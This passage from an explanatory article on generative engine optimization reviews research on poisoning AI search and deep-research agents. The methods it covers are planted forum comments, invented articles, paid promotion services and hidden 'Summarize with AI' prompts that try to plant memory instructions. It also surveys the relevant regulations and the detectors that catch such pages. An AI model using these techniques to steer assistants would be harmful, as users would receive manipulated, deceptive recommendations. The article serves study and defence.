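The results are much better than in Shah and Ozgur's experiment, but newer models may be only part of the reason. Shah and Ozgur removed questions that a model could answer from memory, whereas a model recommending antivirus software can draw on training data about the main brands. That gives it some basis for treating a new brand with caution.

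### A few words on a page that agents already read

Both experiments inserted the planted page directly into the results. A real seller has to get its content there, for example by adding a comment to a page that search tools already return.

In *Deep-Research Agents Can Be Poisoned via User-Generated Content*, Zhang, Triedman and Shmatikov (2026) tested this on deep-research agents, which run many searches and write a long report with citations. They asked three open-source agents 176 questions on 11 topics, from brunch restaurants to canceling a Comcast subscription. For each topic and agent, they picked the user-written page that the searches returned most often, typically a Reddit thread. Before the agent received the search summary of that page, their software added about 13 words promoting an invented product or business, so nothing false appeared on the real web.

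| | Co-STORM | STORM | OmniThink |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search returned the altered page | 60.6% | 76.2% | 57.4% |
| Report named the invention, if the search returned the page | 50.6% | 48.6% | 37.8% |
| Report named the invention, out of all reports | 30.7% | 37.1% | 21.7% |

The attack reached 22% to 37% of all reports. The abstract's higher figures, 38% to 51%, come from the middle row. Even the lower rates are high for 13 words on one page, given that the attacker doesn't need to know how users will phrase their questions.

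Burying the promotion in a full discussion reduced its influence less than one might hope. Zhang and colleagues added about 130 words to the end of whole Reddit threads, on up to three pages per topic. The planted text made up at most 4% of what the agents retrieved, but between 18% and 31% of all reports still named the invention it promoted.

Altered pages had less effect on some topics. Searches about muscle-building and weight-loss supplements almost never returned the altered page. Searches about cryptocurrency did return it, but the reports then named the invented currency in only 0% to 30% of cases, depending on the agent. For brunch restaurants, the range was 30% to 89%.

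Zhang and colleagues later got a worse result with 460 supplement questions adapted from Reddit communities, mostly about compounds with little official evidence behind them. In that test, 10% of the reports named a compound that doesn't exist.

All three agents used GPT-4o-mini, a small and now old model. The researchers did not attack any commercial agents, but they counted how often such agents cite user-written pages. These pages made up 12.1% of Gemini Deep Research's citations and only three of OpenAI Deep Research's 748. OpenAI's agent may therefore be much less exposed to this kind of attack, although it could read such pages without citing them.

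### Inventing the topic

Liu, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *From Public Posts to AI-Search Citations*, posted 27 false articles on nine public platforms that AI search products often cite, including YouTube and Medium. The articles covered an engineering concept that doesn't exist, an invented statistic in the debate over whether AI will replace junior programmers, and a fictitious keyboard. For a week, the researchers asked ten AI search products five questions a day about each subject.

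| Subject | Products that cited an article | Answers citing one, out of at most 350 | Answers repeating a planted detail, once a product had begun citing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invented concept | 8 of 10 | 129 | 32.2% |
| Programmer debate | 3 of 10 | 16 | 3.5% |
| Fictitious keyboard | 3 of 10 | 31 | 4.7% |

Southern (2026), in *AI Search Tools Cited A Made-Up Concept Within A Week, Paper Finds*, reports that four English-language tools cited the concept: ChatGPT, Google AI, Grok and Perplexity. The other four products are Chinese: Doubao, Kimi, Wenxin and Yuanbao.

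False claims about the other two subjects mostly didn't spread. Even when a product cited an article about the keyboard, its answer rarely repeated the false details, so a citation alone doesn't show that a page changed the answer.

Liu and colleagues repeated the test with ten more made-up subjects, including a toy, a bookstore and a theme park, and posted three articles on each. Assistants cited the articles on nine of the ten, and 32.4% of all 2,100 answers included such a citation. The assistants seem to have missed the tenth because they misread its name.

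The invented toy may have done better than the equally fictional keyboard because of the questions asked. The keyboard questions moved from typing needs to comparisons and a decision to buy, which thousands of real pages address. If someone asks about an invented toy by name, the planted articles are the only pages on the subject. Liu and colleagues changed the subject, the competition and the kind of question together, so they can't separate the effects.

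An assistant can also keep citing false articles after they are deleted. The researchers deleted the first set after eleven days, but Doubao was still citing the ones about the concept four days later.

In 2024 a researcher posted two preprints about an invented disease on an academic networking site. The researcher thanked Starfleet Academy in them and stated in one that the paper was made up. Within weeks, ThePrint reported, Copilot, Gemini, Perplexity and ChatGPT were treating the disease as real, and Perplexity gave its prevalence as one in 90,000. Some scientists also cited the preprints, according to Smithsonian Magazine.

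The second example had more mixed results. The Decoder searched for "Kyloren syndrome", a condition made up for a parody paper and named after a Star Wars villain. Google's AI Overview presented the condition as medical fact. Perplexity didn't cite the paper, and ChatGPT pointed out that it was satire.

### Promotion for sale

Companies already sell what these researchers tested. Liu and colleagues paid a Chinese GEO firm $14 to promote an invented imaging technique. Within 28 minutes of payment, the firm had published 13 posts on five sites, using accounts that had earlier posted about unrelated businesses. Within another hour, Doubao cited one of the posts and repeated its invented details. This was a single purchase on a topic with no competition, so it doesn't show how often such services succeed. Chinese television has also exposed the promotion of fictitious products to AI assistants.

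After Zhang and colleagues released an early draft, the moderators of a Reddit forum on supplements recognized that their forum was a target and tightened moderation.

Some companies try to influence assistants without going through search. Microsoft reported in 2026 that "Summarize with AI" links on some websites carry hidden prompts. Clicking one opens an assistant with a request already filled in, which can ask for a summary and also tell the assistant to remember the company as a trustworthy source. The assistant receives the promotion as part of the user's own message, and if it has a memory, the instruction could affect later conversations. The links show that companies are trying this, but not how often it works. Rules against such practices came later.

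### What separates the successes from the failures

Four explanations for why promotional and false pages sway assistants come up repeatedly, though the evidence for them is uneven: the page has little competition on its topic, its host site is trusted, it appears at the top of the results, or the agent stops searching too early.

Thin competition is the best-supported explanation. It fits the results for the invented concept, the nine further inventions and the diseases, and the weak results in the programmer debate. It also fits Chen and Koudas's finding that third-party pages matter far more for small vendors than for famous ones. But competition doesn't protect every model. In Chen, Ren and colleagues' test, Gemini 3 Flash recommended the target in most of the cases with fake agreement, even though seven real results remained on the page beside the three planted ones.

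The host site also matters, at least for whether AI search selects a page from the live web as a source. Liu and colleagues wrote five pairs of matching articles about little-known travel destinations, and put one article of each pair on a platform that AI search products often cite and the other on a site they rarely or never cite. In all five pairs, the article on the often-cited platform appeared in answers sooner. The best of the rarely cited sites needed 20 articles to appear at all, and 40 articles on a self-hosted blog earned no citation within a week.

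"Trusted" may be the wrong word for these platforms, though, because 15 of the 22 that Liu and colleagues tested had low or medium barriers to opening an account and posting. The platforms' advantage may come mainly from search tools that index them quickly and return them often. That would fit Chen and Koudas's finding that revealing publishers' names had only a small effect on which products a model chose.

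The evidence that top rank makes a page more persuasive is weaker than the GPT-5 result suggests. Shah and Ozgur think the models treat the first result as the most reliable, but they tested no other position, so the same article might have misled the models just as much in fifth place. Chen, Ren and colleagues varied the position and found that it made little difference. Success in swaying the models rose with the number of different sources that agreed, while repeating the same source added nothing. A page still has to appear in the search results. The agents that Zhang and colleagues tested never named a made-up item unless the search had returned the altered page.

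The models Shah and Ozgur tested also failed to search further. GPT-5 made almost as many searches and page reads with the false article as without it, even though true articles contradicted it. GPT-5 and o3, which searched the most, kept a larger share of their accuracy than o1 and GPT-4o, but they are also stronger models, so the extra searching may not be the reason. More searching doesn't always help either. On one question, GPT-5 made 162 tool calls and still put the events in the wrong order.

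Further searching helps only if it turns up independent evidence. Zhang and colleagues' agents ran many searches per report and kept returning to the same few pages. OmniThink, for example, retrieved the same YouTube video for 11 questions about comparing products. If one seller has written several of the pages, an agent that looks for a second opinion may find the same seller again.

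## Where honest optimization ends and manipulation begins

A seller who plants a comment on Reddit and a seller who adds seat depths to a product page both want an assistant to recommend their chair, and both change text that it may read. Google does not object to that goal, and in May 2026 it released a guide to optimizing websites for its AI answers (Google, 2026). The same month, it clarified that its spam policies also cover those answers (PPC Land, 2026), leaving sellers to work out for themselves which document applies to their plans.

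### One goal, pursued through the same text

Honest and dishonest sellers can both add statistics to a page. A model that reads only the page may not be able to tell a real durability test from an invented one.

Martinez describes both kinds of seller with one formula. Let d be a page, T a rewrite of it, Y the assistant's answer and m a measure of visibility, such as whether the answer cites the page. The seller wants the rewrite with the largest average gain:

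gain(T) = average of [ m(Y(T(d))) − m(Y(d)) ]

Honest and dishonest sellers try to maximize the same thing, but honest sellers rule out some rewrites. Wen and colleagues similarly describe benign optimizers as keeping content true and verifiable, and malicious ones as dropping those constraints to gain exposure.

A dishonest seller can use every rewrite that an honest seller can, plus others, so unless someone penalizes dishonesty, the dishonest seller's best result is at least as good as the honest seller's. Wen and colleagues expect firms that hide their commercial motives to outperform firms that advertise openly, which would push more firms to hide their motives.

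### Four tests and six pages

Martinez proposes four tests for a rewritten page, which has to pass all of them:

- **Facts preserved:** the facts and their qualifications are still true after the rewrite.
- **Evidence authentic:** a reader could verify the statistics, reviews and references.
- **No commands to the model:** the text informs the user and does not instruct the assistant.
- **Disclosure and fairness:** the page discloses its commercial interest and does not invent faults in rival products.

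The table applies them to six things that a chair maker, or someone it pays, might publish.

| Page | Facts preserved | Evidence authentic | No commands | Disclosure and fairness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clearer specification sheet | Pass | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Maker's "best chairs" list with its own chair first | Pass, if accurate | Depends on whether anyone compared the chairs | Pass | Unclear |
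| Affiliate review site | Usually pass | Depends on whether anyone tested the chairs | Pass | Depends on disclosure |
| Unlabeled paid forum posts | Varies | Often fail | Pass | Fail |
| Invented statistic | Fail | Fail | Pass | Varies |
| Hidden text instructing the assistant | Varies | Varies | Fail | Fail |

The specification sheet is a clear case of honest optimization. Replacing "generous seat" with the measured seat depth helps the buyer as much as the seller, and buyers know that a maker's product page isn't independent advice. The sheet could still mislead them if it were made to sound more confident by dropping a qualification, such as a weight limit that applies only on hard floors.

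Publishing an invented statistic goes beyond honest optimization, even if nobody meant to deceive. A company may ask a language model to make its page more persuasive, and the model may add a figure with no source. Publishing that figure unchecked misleads readers as much as a deliberate lie would.

Hidden instructions fail even if the chair is excellent and everything else on the page is true. Paid forum posts fail on disclosure even if the writer owns and likes the chair, because readers assume the writer has nothing to gain. If the writer has never sat in the chair, the post is also fabricated evidence.

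Affiliate sites, which earn a commission when a reader buys through their links, are harder to judge. A site passes if it tests chairs and discloses its commissions, and fails if it claims to have tested chairs it didn't. But an honest tester might find three chairs about equally good and list the one with the highest commission first. Everything on the page may be true, and none of the four tests covers how the site chose the order.

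### The accurate list with the maker's own chair on top

Companies publish lists that rank themselves first, often in bulk. In *GEO Is the New SEO*, Kapelke (2025) describes asking ChatGPT for the best SEO agency for cybersecurity companies. First Page Sage consistently appeared near the top, and ChatGPT described it as "frequently ranked No. 1 in lists of cybersecurity SEO agencies." ChatGPT linked to First Page Sage's own website, where a detailed analysis explained why the company outranks its competitors. The company had about 70 such pages for different industries.

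Visitors to that page can see whose website it is. But ChatGPT's answer presented the company's opinion of itself as something that "lists" frequently report, as if several publishers agreed. A page can therefore pass the disclosure test for its human visitors and still mislead the assistant's users, who may never open it.

The fairness half of that test is also weak here, because Martinez rules out only fabricated disparagement. Without fabricating anything, a chair maker can rank chairs by the one feature in which its own chair excels, leave out its strongest rival, and describe the others accurately in a sentence each. Readers also can't check "best" against the facts the way they could check a seat depth.

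Some chair makers' lists can be judged by what they imply about their evidence. If a list gives the impression that someone tested ten chairs and the maker's chair won, that testing must have taken place. Otherwise, the ranking is invented evidence. If the maker openly presents its own chair alongside some alternatives, the list is ordinary advertising and passes. The tests for manipulation can't decide the case in between, where the comparison is real but the maker chose the criteria because its chair would win on them. Those tests cover only what is on the page, and the fault lies in what the maker left out.

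Such lists may do less for their makers than the First Page Sage case suggests. The SEO analyst Lily Ray, writing in Search Engine Journal, looked at companies that sell to other businesses and rank themselves first in their own lists. When Google's AI answers cited such a list, they left its maker out of the recommendation about 69% of the time, usually in favour of established market leaders. The other 31% doesn't measure the lists' effect, since Google might have recommended some of those companies anyway. The preference for established names also doesn't show that Google detected the lists' self-promotion, and it would hurt a small maker whose chair really is the best.

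### Google's spam policies

Google defines spam as techniques that deceive users or manipulate its search systems into featuring content prominently. In May, it updated the definition to explicitly include attempts to manipulate AI answers in Google Search. According to PPC Land, the update clarified existing rules and added no new ones.

Those rules treat the six pages rather differently from Martinez's tests:

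- **Hidden text:** Google bans text placed on a page solely to manipulate search engines, such as white text on a white background. It allows text that appears when a visitor opens a tab, and text meant for screen readers.
- **Affiliate sites:** Google objects to "thin" sites that copy the merchant's descriptions and add nothing. It approves of original reviews, rigorous testing and product comparisons.
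- **Paid posts:** Google bans spammy posts on forums. It also bans paying for links, or sending someone a product in exchange for a write-up with a link, unless the page's code marks the link as sponsored or tells search engines to ignore it.
- **Invented statistics:** no clause covers them directly. The closest one bans attracting users by intentionally displaying false information about a business or service.
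- **Self-ranking lists:** no clause mentions them.

The rule on links shows how Google's aims differ from a buyer's. Google uses the mark in the code to discount the link, but readers can't see the mark on the page. A paid post could satisfy this rule and still fail Martinez's disclosure test.

Google treats self-ranking lists as a problem, although the policy doesn't name them. Search Engine Roundtable's *Google Is Aware Of And Warns Against Self-Serving Listicles* (2026) reports that a spokesperson told The Verge the company knew about low-quality lists of this kind and was working to combat them. Google could also use its rule against "scaled content abuse", which covers many pages made mainly to manipulate rankings and of little value to users. That rule might apply to a company with 300 nearly identical lists, but probably not to a chair maker with one.

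The policies apply to any site that wants to appear in Google's results, but not to ChatGPT or Claude, whose operators choose their own sources. Google enforces the policies with automated systems and sometimes human reviewers, and it can lower a site's rank or remove the site. When a reviewer imposes a penalty, which Google calls a manual action, Google notifies the owner, who can ask for reconsideration (Google, 2024).

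The penalty can depend on where the reader is. One Google policy targets third-party pages placed on a well-known site mainly to benefit from its ranking, such as a page about casinos on a medical site. Google may penalize those pages outside the European Economic Area, but within it may instead rank them separately from the rest of the site. Eligible owners there can also take a dispute to mediation. Google could therefore penalize an advertiser's chair guide on a newspaper's website in searches from Boston but not from Berlin.

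Google began a spam update in June 2026 that enforces these policies. Google hasn't said how it will enforce the clause on AI answers, according to Search Engine Journal's *Google's Spam Update Now Reaches AI Answers. Enforcement Is Hard*. The article adds that nobody outside Google knows where it draws the line between earning a mention and engineering one.

### China's voluntary standards and its advertising law

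In March 2026, China's annual consumer-rights broadcast reported that GEO firms were flooding online platforms with promotional articles to sway AI recommendations, according to CGTN (2026). Industry bodies then issued standards for GEO services. Pentzek (2026), in *China Wrote The First GEO Rulebook After A TV Scandal*, describes them as voluntary rules on visibility metrics, vendor contracts, pricing and manipulation.

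The China General Chamber of Commerce released a standard in June that took effect on 1 July. It classifies violations as ordinary, serious or major and sets out how to handle each, according to Jinri Redian's *共筑AI营销合规新生态* (2026), a promotional article about a GEO firm that helped to draft the standard. A second standard took effect on 12 August and covers information, including how to grade sources.

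These standards mainly target the firms that sell GEO, whereas Google's policies bind websites. Targeting these firms is sensible because one firm may write for hundreds of clients. But a voluntary standard binds only those who adopt it, and buyers can't easily check whether a firm complies. Guanghe Weilai's *从“谁定了标准”到“标准管不管用”* (2026) compares the situation to accounting rules that require a company to keep books but don't tell it how to record anything. The company, itself a GEO vendor, wants firms to publish the period, definition, data source, sample and checking method behind every result they advertise.

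A launch event in October showed why that would help. In *智启生态·可信致远*, published on the website of Xinhua, China's state news agency, Wu (2026) reports that the website's operator led the drafting of a GEO standard and also sold GEO services. A speaker from the operator said that a car maker it served had reached 98% on both overall visibility and top-three recommendations. Wu gives no sample or method for the figure. Wu also quotes the head of the China Advertising Association, who said at the event that assistants give heavy weight to content from central state media. A company that leads the drafting of a standard and sells access to such content has an obvious interest in how the standard grades sources.

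China's binding law is stricter about the self-ranking list than either the standards or Martinez's tests. Li, Ni and colleagues (2026), in *去话术滤镜，反营销内卷*, explain that the Advertising Law forbids words such as "best" in advertisements, with some exemptions. In June 2026 the market regulator published an enforcement guide on the data, surveys and rankings quoted in advertisements. Under the guide, an advertiser can't use one of those exemptions if its claim to be "best" or "first" covers an area smaller than a province or a product category narrower than the official industry classification. A chair maker therefore can't invent a category such as "chairs for tall programmers" and call itself the best in it. If the regulator treats a maker's list as an advertisement, the list could be unlawful even if every specification in it is correct.

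*On the Economic Law Regulation of Generative Engine Optimization* (Ge, 2026) proposes four criteria for deciding whether GEO is lawful in China: truthfulness, transparency, legitimacy and proportionality. Truthfulness and transparency closely resemble Martinez's tests. Proportionality has no counterpart in those tests and could address a gap in them. Martinez's tests apply to one page at a time, so a firm could publish hundreds of accurate, labeled posts that all pass and still crowd everyone else out of the search results.

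Ge would apply existing rules on false publicity, advertising labels and unfair competition, while others want new ones. GALA, a network of advertising lawyers, reported in April that Chinese standard-setting groups had discussed adding clauses on AI data poisoning and deceptive marketing to the Anti-Unfair Competition Law.

### American rules on endorsements and fake reviews

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer-protection law, judges marketing by what it would lead a buyer to believe. Under its Endorsement Guides, revised in 2023, people who recommend a product must clearly disclose any connection to the seller, such as a payment, a free chair or a commission, if readers wouldn't expect it and it could affect how much they trust the recommendation. The Guides explain how the FTC applies the general ban on deceptive practices and carry no penalties of their own.

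An FTC rule on reviews and testimonials, in force since October 2024, bans businesses from writing, buying or selling reviews attributed to people who don't exist or never used the product. It also bans paying for reviews on the condition that they be positive or negative. Courts can impose penalties of more than $50,000 for each knowing violation.

Together, the Guides and the rule cover most of what a chair maker might do on forums and review sites. Unlabeled paid posts are deceptive, and an affiliate site must disclose its commissions. The general ban on deceptive advertising covers the invented statistic, because advertisers must have evidence for a factual claim before making it.

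The 2024 US rule also prohibits a company from passing off a website it controls as an independent reviewer of products that include its own. This provision doesn't apply if the chair maker publishes its self-ranking list under its own name. If it publishes the same list on a site that poses as an independent chair reviewer, it breaks the rule, even if the list is accurate. Chinese advertising law instead regulates the use of the word "best" itself.

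Assistants make the American approach less effective. As Wen and colleagues point out, advertising law relies on labels such as "Ad" or "Sponsored" that people see when they read the promotion. An assistant can repeat a sentence from a sponsored review without the label, so the user doesn't learn that anyone paid, even though the writer followed the rules. The FTC's rules also focus on misleading consumers and don't specifically address hidden text that instructs a model.

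### Rules for publishers nobody can identify

Each of these rules binds a particular party, whether a website owner, a GEO firm, an advertiser or a paid reviewer. But an assistant reading a forum comment that praises a chair sees only a username and a few sentences, so it can't tell whether the writer is a satisfied customer, the maker's marketing department or a contractor abroad. One could object that a rule against undisclosed payment is of little use to an assistant that can't see who was paid.

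Zhang and colleagues at Cornell Tech ran experiments on planted comments that support this objection. They wrote the comments to resemble ordinary users' opinions, which may also help such text get past moderators. An assistant that ignored forums altogether would also lose the honest advice in them.

Platforms' own moderation is uneven. Zhang and colleagues cite research on Reddit in which well-organized communities moderated much more, while others consistently upvoted low-credibility content. They also describe an editor on Chinese Wikipedia who wrote hundreds of fake articles about Russian history that went undiscovered for over a decade. These examples show that false text can survive for a long time, but not how often it does. Zhang and colleagues did not measure how long planted comments last on real forums.

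Penalties can also hurt the wrong people. Google notes that site owners often don't know about the spam that users add to their pages. If Google demotes a thread because of a comment that a seller planted, the forum loses visitors and honest posters lose readers. The seller loses one comment and can write another elsewhere.

The best reply is that many sellers do have a name to protect. Cheating pays only if

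extra profit from cheating > chance of being caught × loss if caught

The same rule against fake forum posts can restrain one seller and have almost no effect on another. Suppose, using invented numbers, that fake posts would earn an established chair maker an extra $20,000, and that it has a 5% chance of being caught. If a penalty and the bad press would cost it $1 million, the expected loss is $50,000, and the posts aren't worth it. A seller with a disposable website and $2,000 to lose faces an expected loss of $100 at the same odds.

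Some evidence suggests that the losses can be real. Search Engine Land reported that several companies lost visibility in Google's results in early 2026, mostly in their sites' blog and guide sections, which often contained dozens or hundreds of lists that ranked the publisher first. Ray, who did the analysis, presumed that the drops would also reduce the companies' visibility in assistants that use Google's results, probably including ChatGPT. That may not hold for ChatGPT, whose sources overlap little with Google's results.

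Google hasn't confirmed that the lists caused the losses. If they did, Google was penalizing a practice that its spam policies don't name. That may scare companies away from such lists, but they can't tell from the policies how many are too many. Clear rules would deter cheating with less harm to honest companies, which wouldn't have to guess what is allowed.

A company with a reputation to protect can also pay someone else to take the risk. The FTC's rule covers businesses that buy fake reviews as well as the people who write them, but an investigator still has to trace the payment. The accounts may reveal little about who is paying, as with the Chinese GEO firm whose accounts had earlier promoted unrelated businesses.

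## Detecting pages written to be cited

An assistant often can't tell who paid for a page, but the company that runs the assistant can look for signs that someone wrote or edited the page to get it cited. Some signs are in the page itself, and others appear only when the page is compared with other pages or with the site's past. Two numbers describe how well a detector works: the share of optimized pages it catches and its false positive rate, which is the share of honest pages it wrongly flags.

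### Declared interest

Some publishers disclose their financial interest. A program can read the code that labels a link as sponsored, recognize the tracking codes in affiliate links, and check whether the site belongs to the maker of the product it recommends. These signs are rarely wrong, because hardly anyone declares a payment they didn't receive. But they don't show whether a review is accurate, since an affiliate site that tested ten chairs has the same kind of links as one that tested none.

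This check misses sellers who don't disclose their commercial interest, and publishers may disclose very little. Allaham and Diakopoulos (2026), in *Synthetic Sources?*, looked for a statement about AI use on 200 pages that a detector had labeled AI-generated, and found none. Publishers may disclose payments more often, since the law can require it. But if an assistant excluded every page that disclosed a commercial interest, sellers would have a reason to stop disclosing it.

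### Unusual word sequences

Perplexity measures how poorly a language model predicts a text. If the model gives the n words of a text the probabilities p₁ to pₙ, then

perplexity = exp(−(ln p₁ + … + ln pₙ) / n)

A text in which the model gave every word a one-in-twenty chance has a perplexity of 20. Gibberish can score in the thousands.

A perplexity filter works against one kind of manipulation, in which an attacker's software searches for a string of words that pushes a product up a model's ranking, because the string is often garbled. *GEO-BENCH* (Nimase, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compared 15 ways of raising a text's ranking, using 729 product descriptions and other texts. The three methods that attach optimized strings raised the text's perplexity by a factor of 1.6 to 9. They also improved rankings the least of the methods in the main comparison.

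Fluent text passes a perplexity filter. All the fluent methods in that comparison lowered perplexity because language models write predictable prose, so a strict filter would remove a clumsy original sooner than its polished rewrite. In a test reported in *When Optimization Becomes Manipulation* (Li, Shao and colleagues, 2026), filtering by perplexity reduced the share of answers that used an optimized page only from 50.32% to 50.03%.

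The cut-off has to suit the material, even for garbled strings. In *SCI-Defense*, Yu, Zeng and colleagues (2026) set one on their own data, and it caught only 22% of 1,776 strings from another project.

### Persuasive writing

A language model can also judge whether a text reads like a sales pitch. Yu and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini score texts on five persuasion devices: appeals to authority, signs of popularity, urgency, comparisons that disparage rivals, and a story that guides the reader to a verdict. Forceful use of even one device is enough to flag a text. In one example, text added to the listing for an engine hose moved it from tenth place to first. The added text describes trying several brands, names two that disappointed, and declares the advertised hose the winner.

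The researchers tested the system on 1,152 attacks of this kind. It caught 89.6% of those written as step-by-step reasoning and 96.2% of those written as customer reviews, and it wrongly flagged 1.2% of 5,754 honest texts. On informational web passages, which are closer to what assistants usually cite, the two detection rates fell to 50% and 77%.

The attacks were also unusually long. A simple length check caught 87% and 80% of them, with about the same false positive rate. When Yu and colleagues cut the attacks to the length of honest listings, the length check became useless. The judge's scores still separated most of them from honest text, but at the chosen cut-off the system barely reduced their success. Shortening the attacks had already reduced how often they reached the top three, from 51% of cases to at most 19%.

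Yu et al. and Nimase et al. both tested their detectors on rewriting methods from the 2023 experiment by Aggarwal et al. Nimase et al. used a model as a judge and, separately, a list of promotional words and phrases such as "top choice". The table shows the share of rewrites that each detector flagged.

| Edit to the text | Judge of Yu and colleagues | Judge of Nimase and colleagues | Word list of Nimase and colleagues |
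|---|---|---|---|
| Quotations added | 70% | 76% | 40% |
| References added | 13% | 63% | 42% |
| Statistics added | 3% | 74% | 19% |
| More confident tone | 2% | 10% | 31% |
| Honest texts wrongly flagged | 1.2% | 6% | 6% |

The judges differ most on added statistics. The stricter cut-off in the first column explains part of the gap, but the judges were also asked different questions, which probably explains more. The first judge scored only persuasion and deliberately ignored whether a claim was true. The second decided whether a text contained anything meant to influence a ranking system rather than inform a buyer.

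Both judges mostly missed the confident tone, one of the features that won citations in the experiment by Vishwakarma and colleagues. The word list did better on tone but missed about four in five of the rewrites with added statistics. Since fluent rewrites also pass a perplexity filter, most of the rewrites with added statistics would have passed both the word list and the filter.

Nimase and colleagues found that flagging a text when either the judge or the word list flags it catches more rewrites, but also raises the share of original texts flagged from 6% to 10%. Even then, the confident rewrites kept more than half of their average gain in rank. Cut-offs also transfer badly between datasets. A cut-off set on four of the datasets to flag 5% of honest texts flagged 43% of them in the fifth.

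Both teams tested rankings of short lists, so the results may not apply to citations by a live assistant. One of the SCI-Defense researchers is affiliated with TopCited.ai, which uses the system.

### AI-written text

GEO firms use language models to write in bulk, so software that recognizes AI-written text might help find their pages. Allaham and Diakopoulos used one such detector, Pangram, to audit what assistants cite. They asked four assistants 712 questions about politics, health and the environment, and could extract the text of 19,154 cited pages. Pangram labeled 3,056 of them, about 16%, as AI-generated. The share was 27.8% for Copilot, 14.7% for Gemini, 9.4% for Perplexity and 7.3% for ChatGPT.

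False flags probably don't explain most of the 16% of cited pages that Pangram flagged as AI-written. Pangram wrongly flagged none of 200 human texts published before 2022, which is still compatible with a false positive rate of up to about 1.5%. At that rate, fewer than 300 of the cited pages would be false flags, unless those pages are harder to classify than the test texts. Pangram also failed to flag 31% of 105 articles from sites that journalists had identified as publishing AI-generated text, so the true share of AI-written pages may well exceed 16%.

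But being AI-written doesn't make a page promotional or inaccurate. Some of the pages labeled AI-written were on earth.gov and on PubMed Central, the US government's archive of research papers. If a researcher used a model to write up honest results, the paper would get the same label as chair reviews that a firm generated by the hundred.

*GEO-Flag* (Chu, Leng and colleagues, 2026) introduces a test set that separates AI writing from optimization. It contains 1,200 unoptimized texts: human-written pages from before October 2022, the same pages after a model corrected their language, and new AI-written articles with the same main facts. Another 2,000 texts are versions of the human and AI texts rewritten using eight families of optimization methods.

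Detectors were scored by F1, which combines the share of optimized pages caught with the share of flags that are correct. Calling every page optimized scores 0.770 on this test and is 63% accurate. Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5, asked directly whether a page was optimized, had F1 scores of 0.776 and 0.771, although their accuracy was clearly better, at about 75%. Pangram, which wasn't designed for the task, scored 0.876. The best existing method used little more than word counts and scored 0.880.

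The word-count method had partly learned to recognize AI writing. Its false positive rates for honest AI-written and human-written texts differed by 56 percentage points. To correct this in another detector, Chu and colleagues trained it on pairs of texts to raise its score when an optimization method rewrote a page and keep the score the same when a model only corrected the language. The detector's F1 rose from 0.862 to 0.944, and the gap between its two false positive rates shrank from 26 to 11 percentage points.

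They then ran this detector on 10,095 pages that Google Search and Gemini's search had returned for 1,000 real queries, and it flagged 8.9% of them. Among pages with a modification date, the share was 7.0% for 2024 and 16.4% for 2026. These are estimates, since nobody knows which live pages were really optimized. Part of the increase may also reflect more AI writing, because the detector still had a gap of 11 points.

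### Quotations and statistics

A more direct check is to follow a claim to its source. If a chair maker's page quotes a back specialist, a program can open the linked interview and look for the quote. If it isn't there, the program has found an actual fault rather than inferred one from style. The same check would catch a figure that a model added while rewriting the page, if the page names a source for it.

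Many claims have no source to open. A manufacturer's own durability test may be genuine even if the data are private and the result can't be confirmed. The check also misses figures that are correct but chosen to make the product look good.

A working link can be part of the deception. Chu and colleagues describe an operator who publishes a false claim on one site and cites it from another. They built a tool that grades links by the kind of source they lead to and how easily a reader can inspect that source. The tool gave low ratings to 69% of 6,663 citations on pages their detector had flagged. In a test with known answers, its ratings were right 83% of the time.

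They ran the tool on live pages only after the detector had flagged them, so the 69% doesn't show that honest pages cite better sources. A low rating also doesn't mean the claim is false, since a forum post may correctly report how long a chair lasted.

### Comparison across pages

Some manipulation can be detected only by comparing pages. Five articles praising a chair may give the same durability figure because five people tested it, or because all five copied one press release. A program can look for shared passages, many similar posts published within minutes of each other, and the earliest page with a given claim. These checks would have easily caught the Chinese GEO firm's burst of posts about an invented imaging technique, but a seller can make detection harder by spreading the posts over months and having a model reword each one.

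Copying is also common among honest publishers. Newspapers print the same news agency report, and shops repeat the manufacturer's specifications. An assistant should count copies as one source, which keeps the information and removes the false impression of agreement.

Zheng, Gema and colleagues (2025), in *GRADA*, used comparison in a different way, to find a planted page that doesn't fit with the others. Such a page often closely resembles the question, so that the search returns it, but has less in common with the honest pages. For every two retrieved pages i and j and the question q, they calculated the strength of a link:

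link(i, j) = max(sim(i, j) − 0.4 × [sim(i, q) + sim(j, q)], 0)

Here sim is a measure of similarity. Suppose two honest pages have a similarity of 0.8 to each other and 0.5 each to the question. The strength of their link is 0.8 − 0.4 × (0.5 + 0.5) = 0.4. A planted page has a similarity of 0.9 to the question but only 0.35 to an honest page, so the formula gives 0.35 − 0.4 × (0.9 + 0.5) = −0.21, which is set to zero. Every page starts with the same score and repeatedly passes part of it along its links. Well-connected pages end up with higher scores, and the model reads only the top five of ten.

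The researchers planted one false page per question. With GPT-3.5 Turbo and a set of ordinary search questions, the method reduced the share of answers that repeated the planted claim from 55.7% to 3.0%, while the better of two standard rerankers reduced it only to 46.5%. On HotpotQA, whose questions require facts from several pages, the method reduced the share from 59% to 10%. But it also lowered the share of correct HotpotQA answers from 64.3% to 50.0% when nothing was planted. Pages that contribute different facts resemble each other less, so the method can discard one that the answer needs. It could also discard the only honest test of a chair among nine promotional pages.

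Zheng and colleagues assume that planted pages are a minority and that a program can merge near-copies first. Several planted pages that agree without copying each other could strengthen one another's scores, and such pages often swayed models in the test by Chen, Ren and colleagues. A faithful rewrite poses a different problem for the method because it keeps the original page's facts and probably most of its resemblance to other honest pages.

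Yu and colleagues tested the opposite pattern, pages unusually similar to their rivals, but dropped the idea. Most of the attacks weren't unusually similar, and including this signal lowered the catch rates from 90% to 81% and from 96% to 71%.

### The history of the site and author

A single page gives a detector little evidence, but a site may have hundreds of pages. *DeGenTWeb* (He, Govindan, and colleagues, 2026) identified sites written mostly by language models. Judging each site by one page missed about 15% of the machine-written sites. Using fifteen pages per site missed about 1.5% and wrongly flagged only 0.12% of the human-written ones. One of the false flags was a site that hosts the Bible, which language models have memorized so well that a detector can mistake it for their writing.

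Many sites are too small for this method. Of about 1.3 million sites drawn from Common Crawl, a public archive of the web, only 117,069 had fifteen pages with enough suitable text. Among those archived between January and July 2026, 20.9% were mostly machine-written, up from 2.0% in late 2022. The mostly machine-written sites sold goods and services more often than others, and many shared an owner. Knowing who owns these sites can help an assistant avoid counting three review sites with one owner as three opinions.

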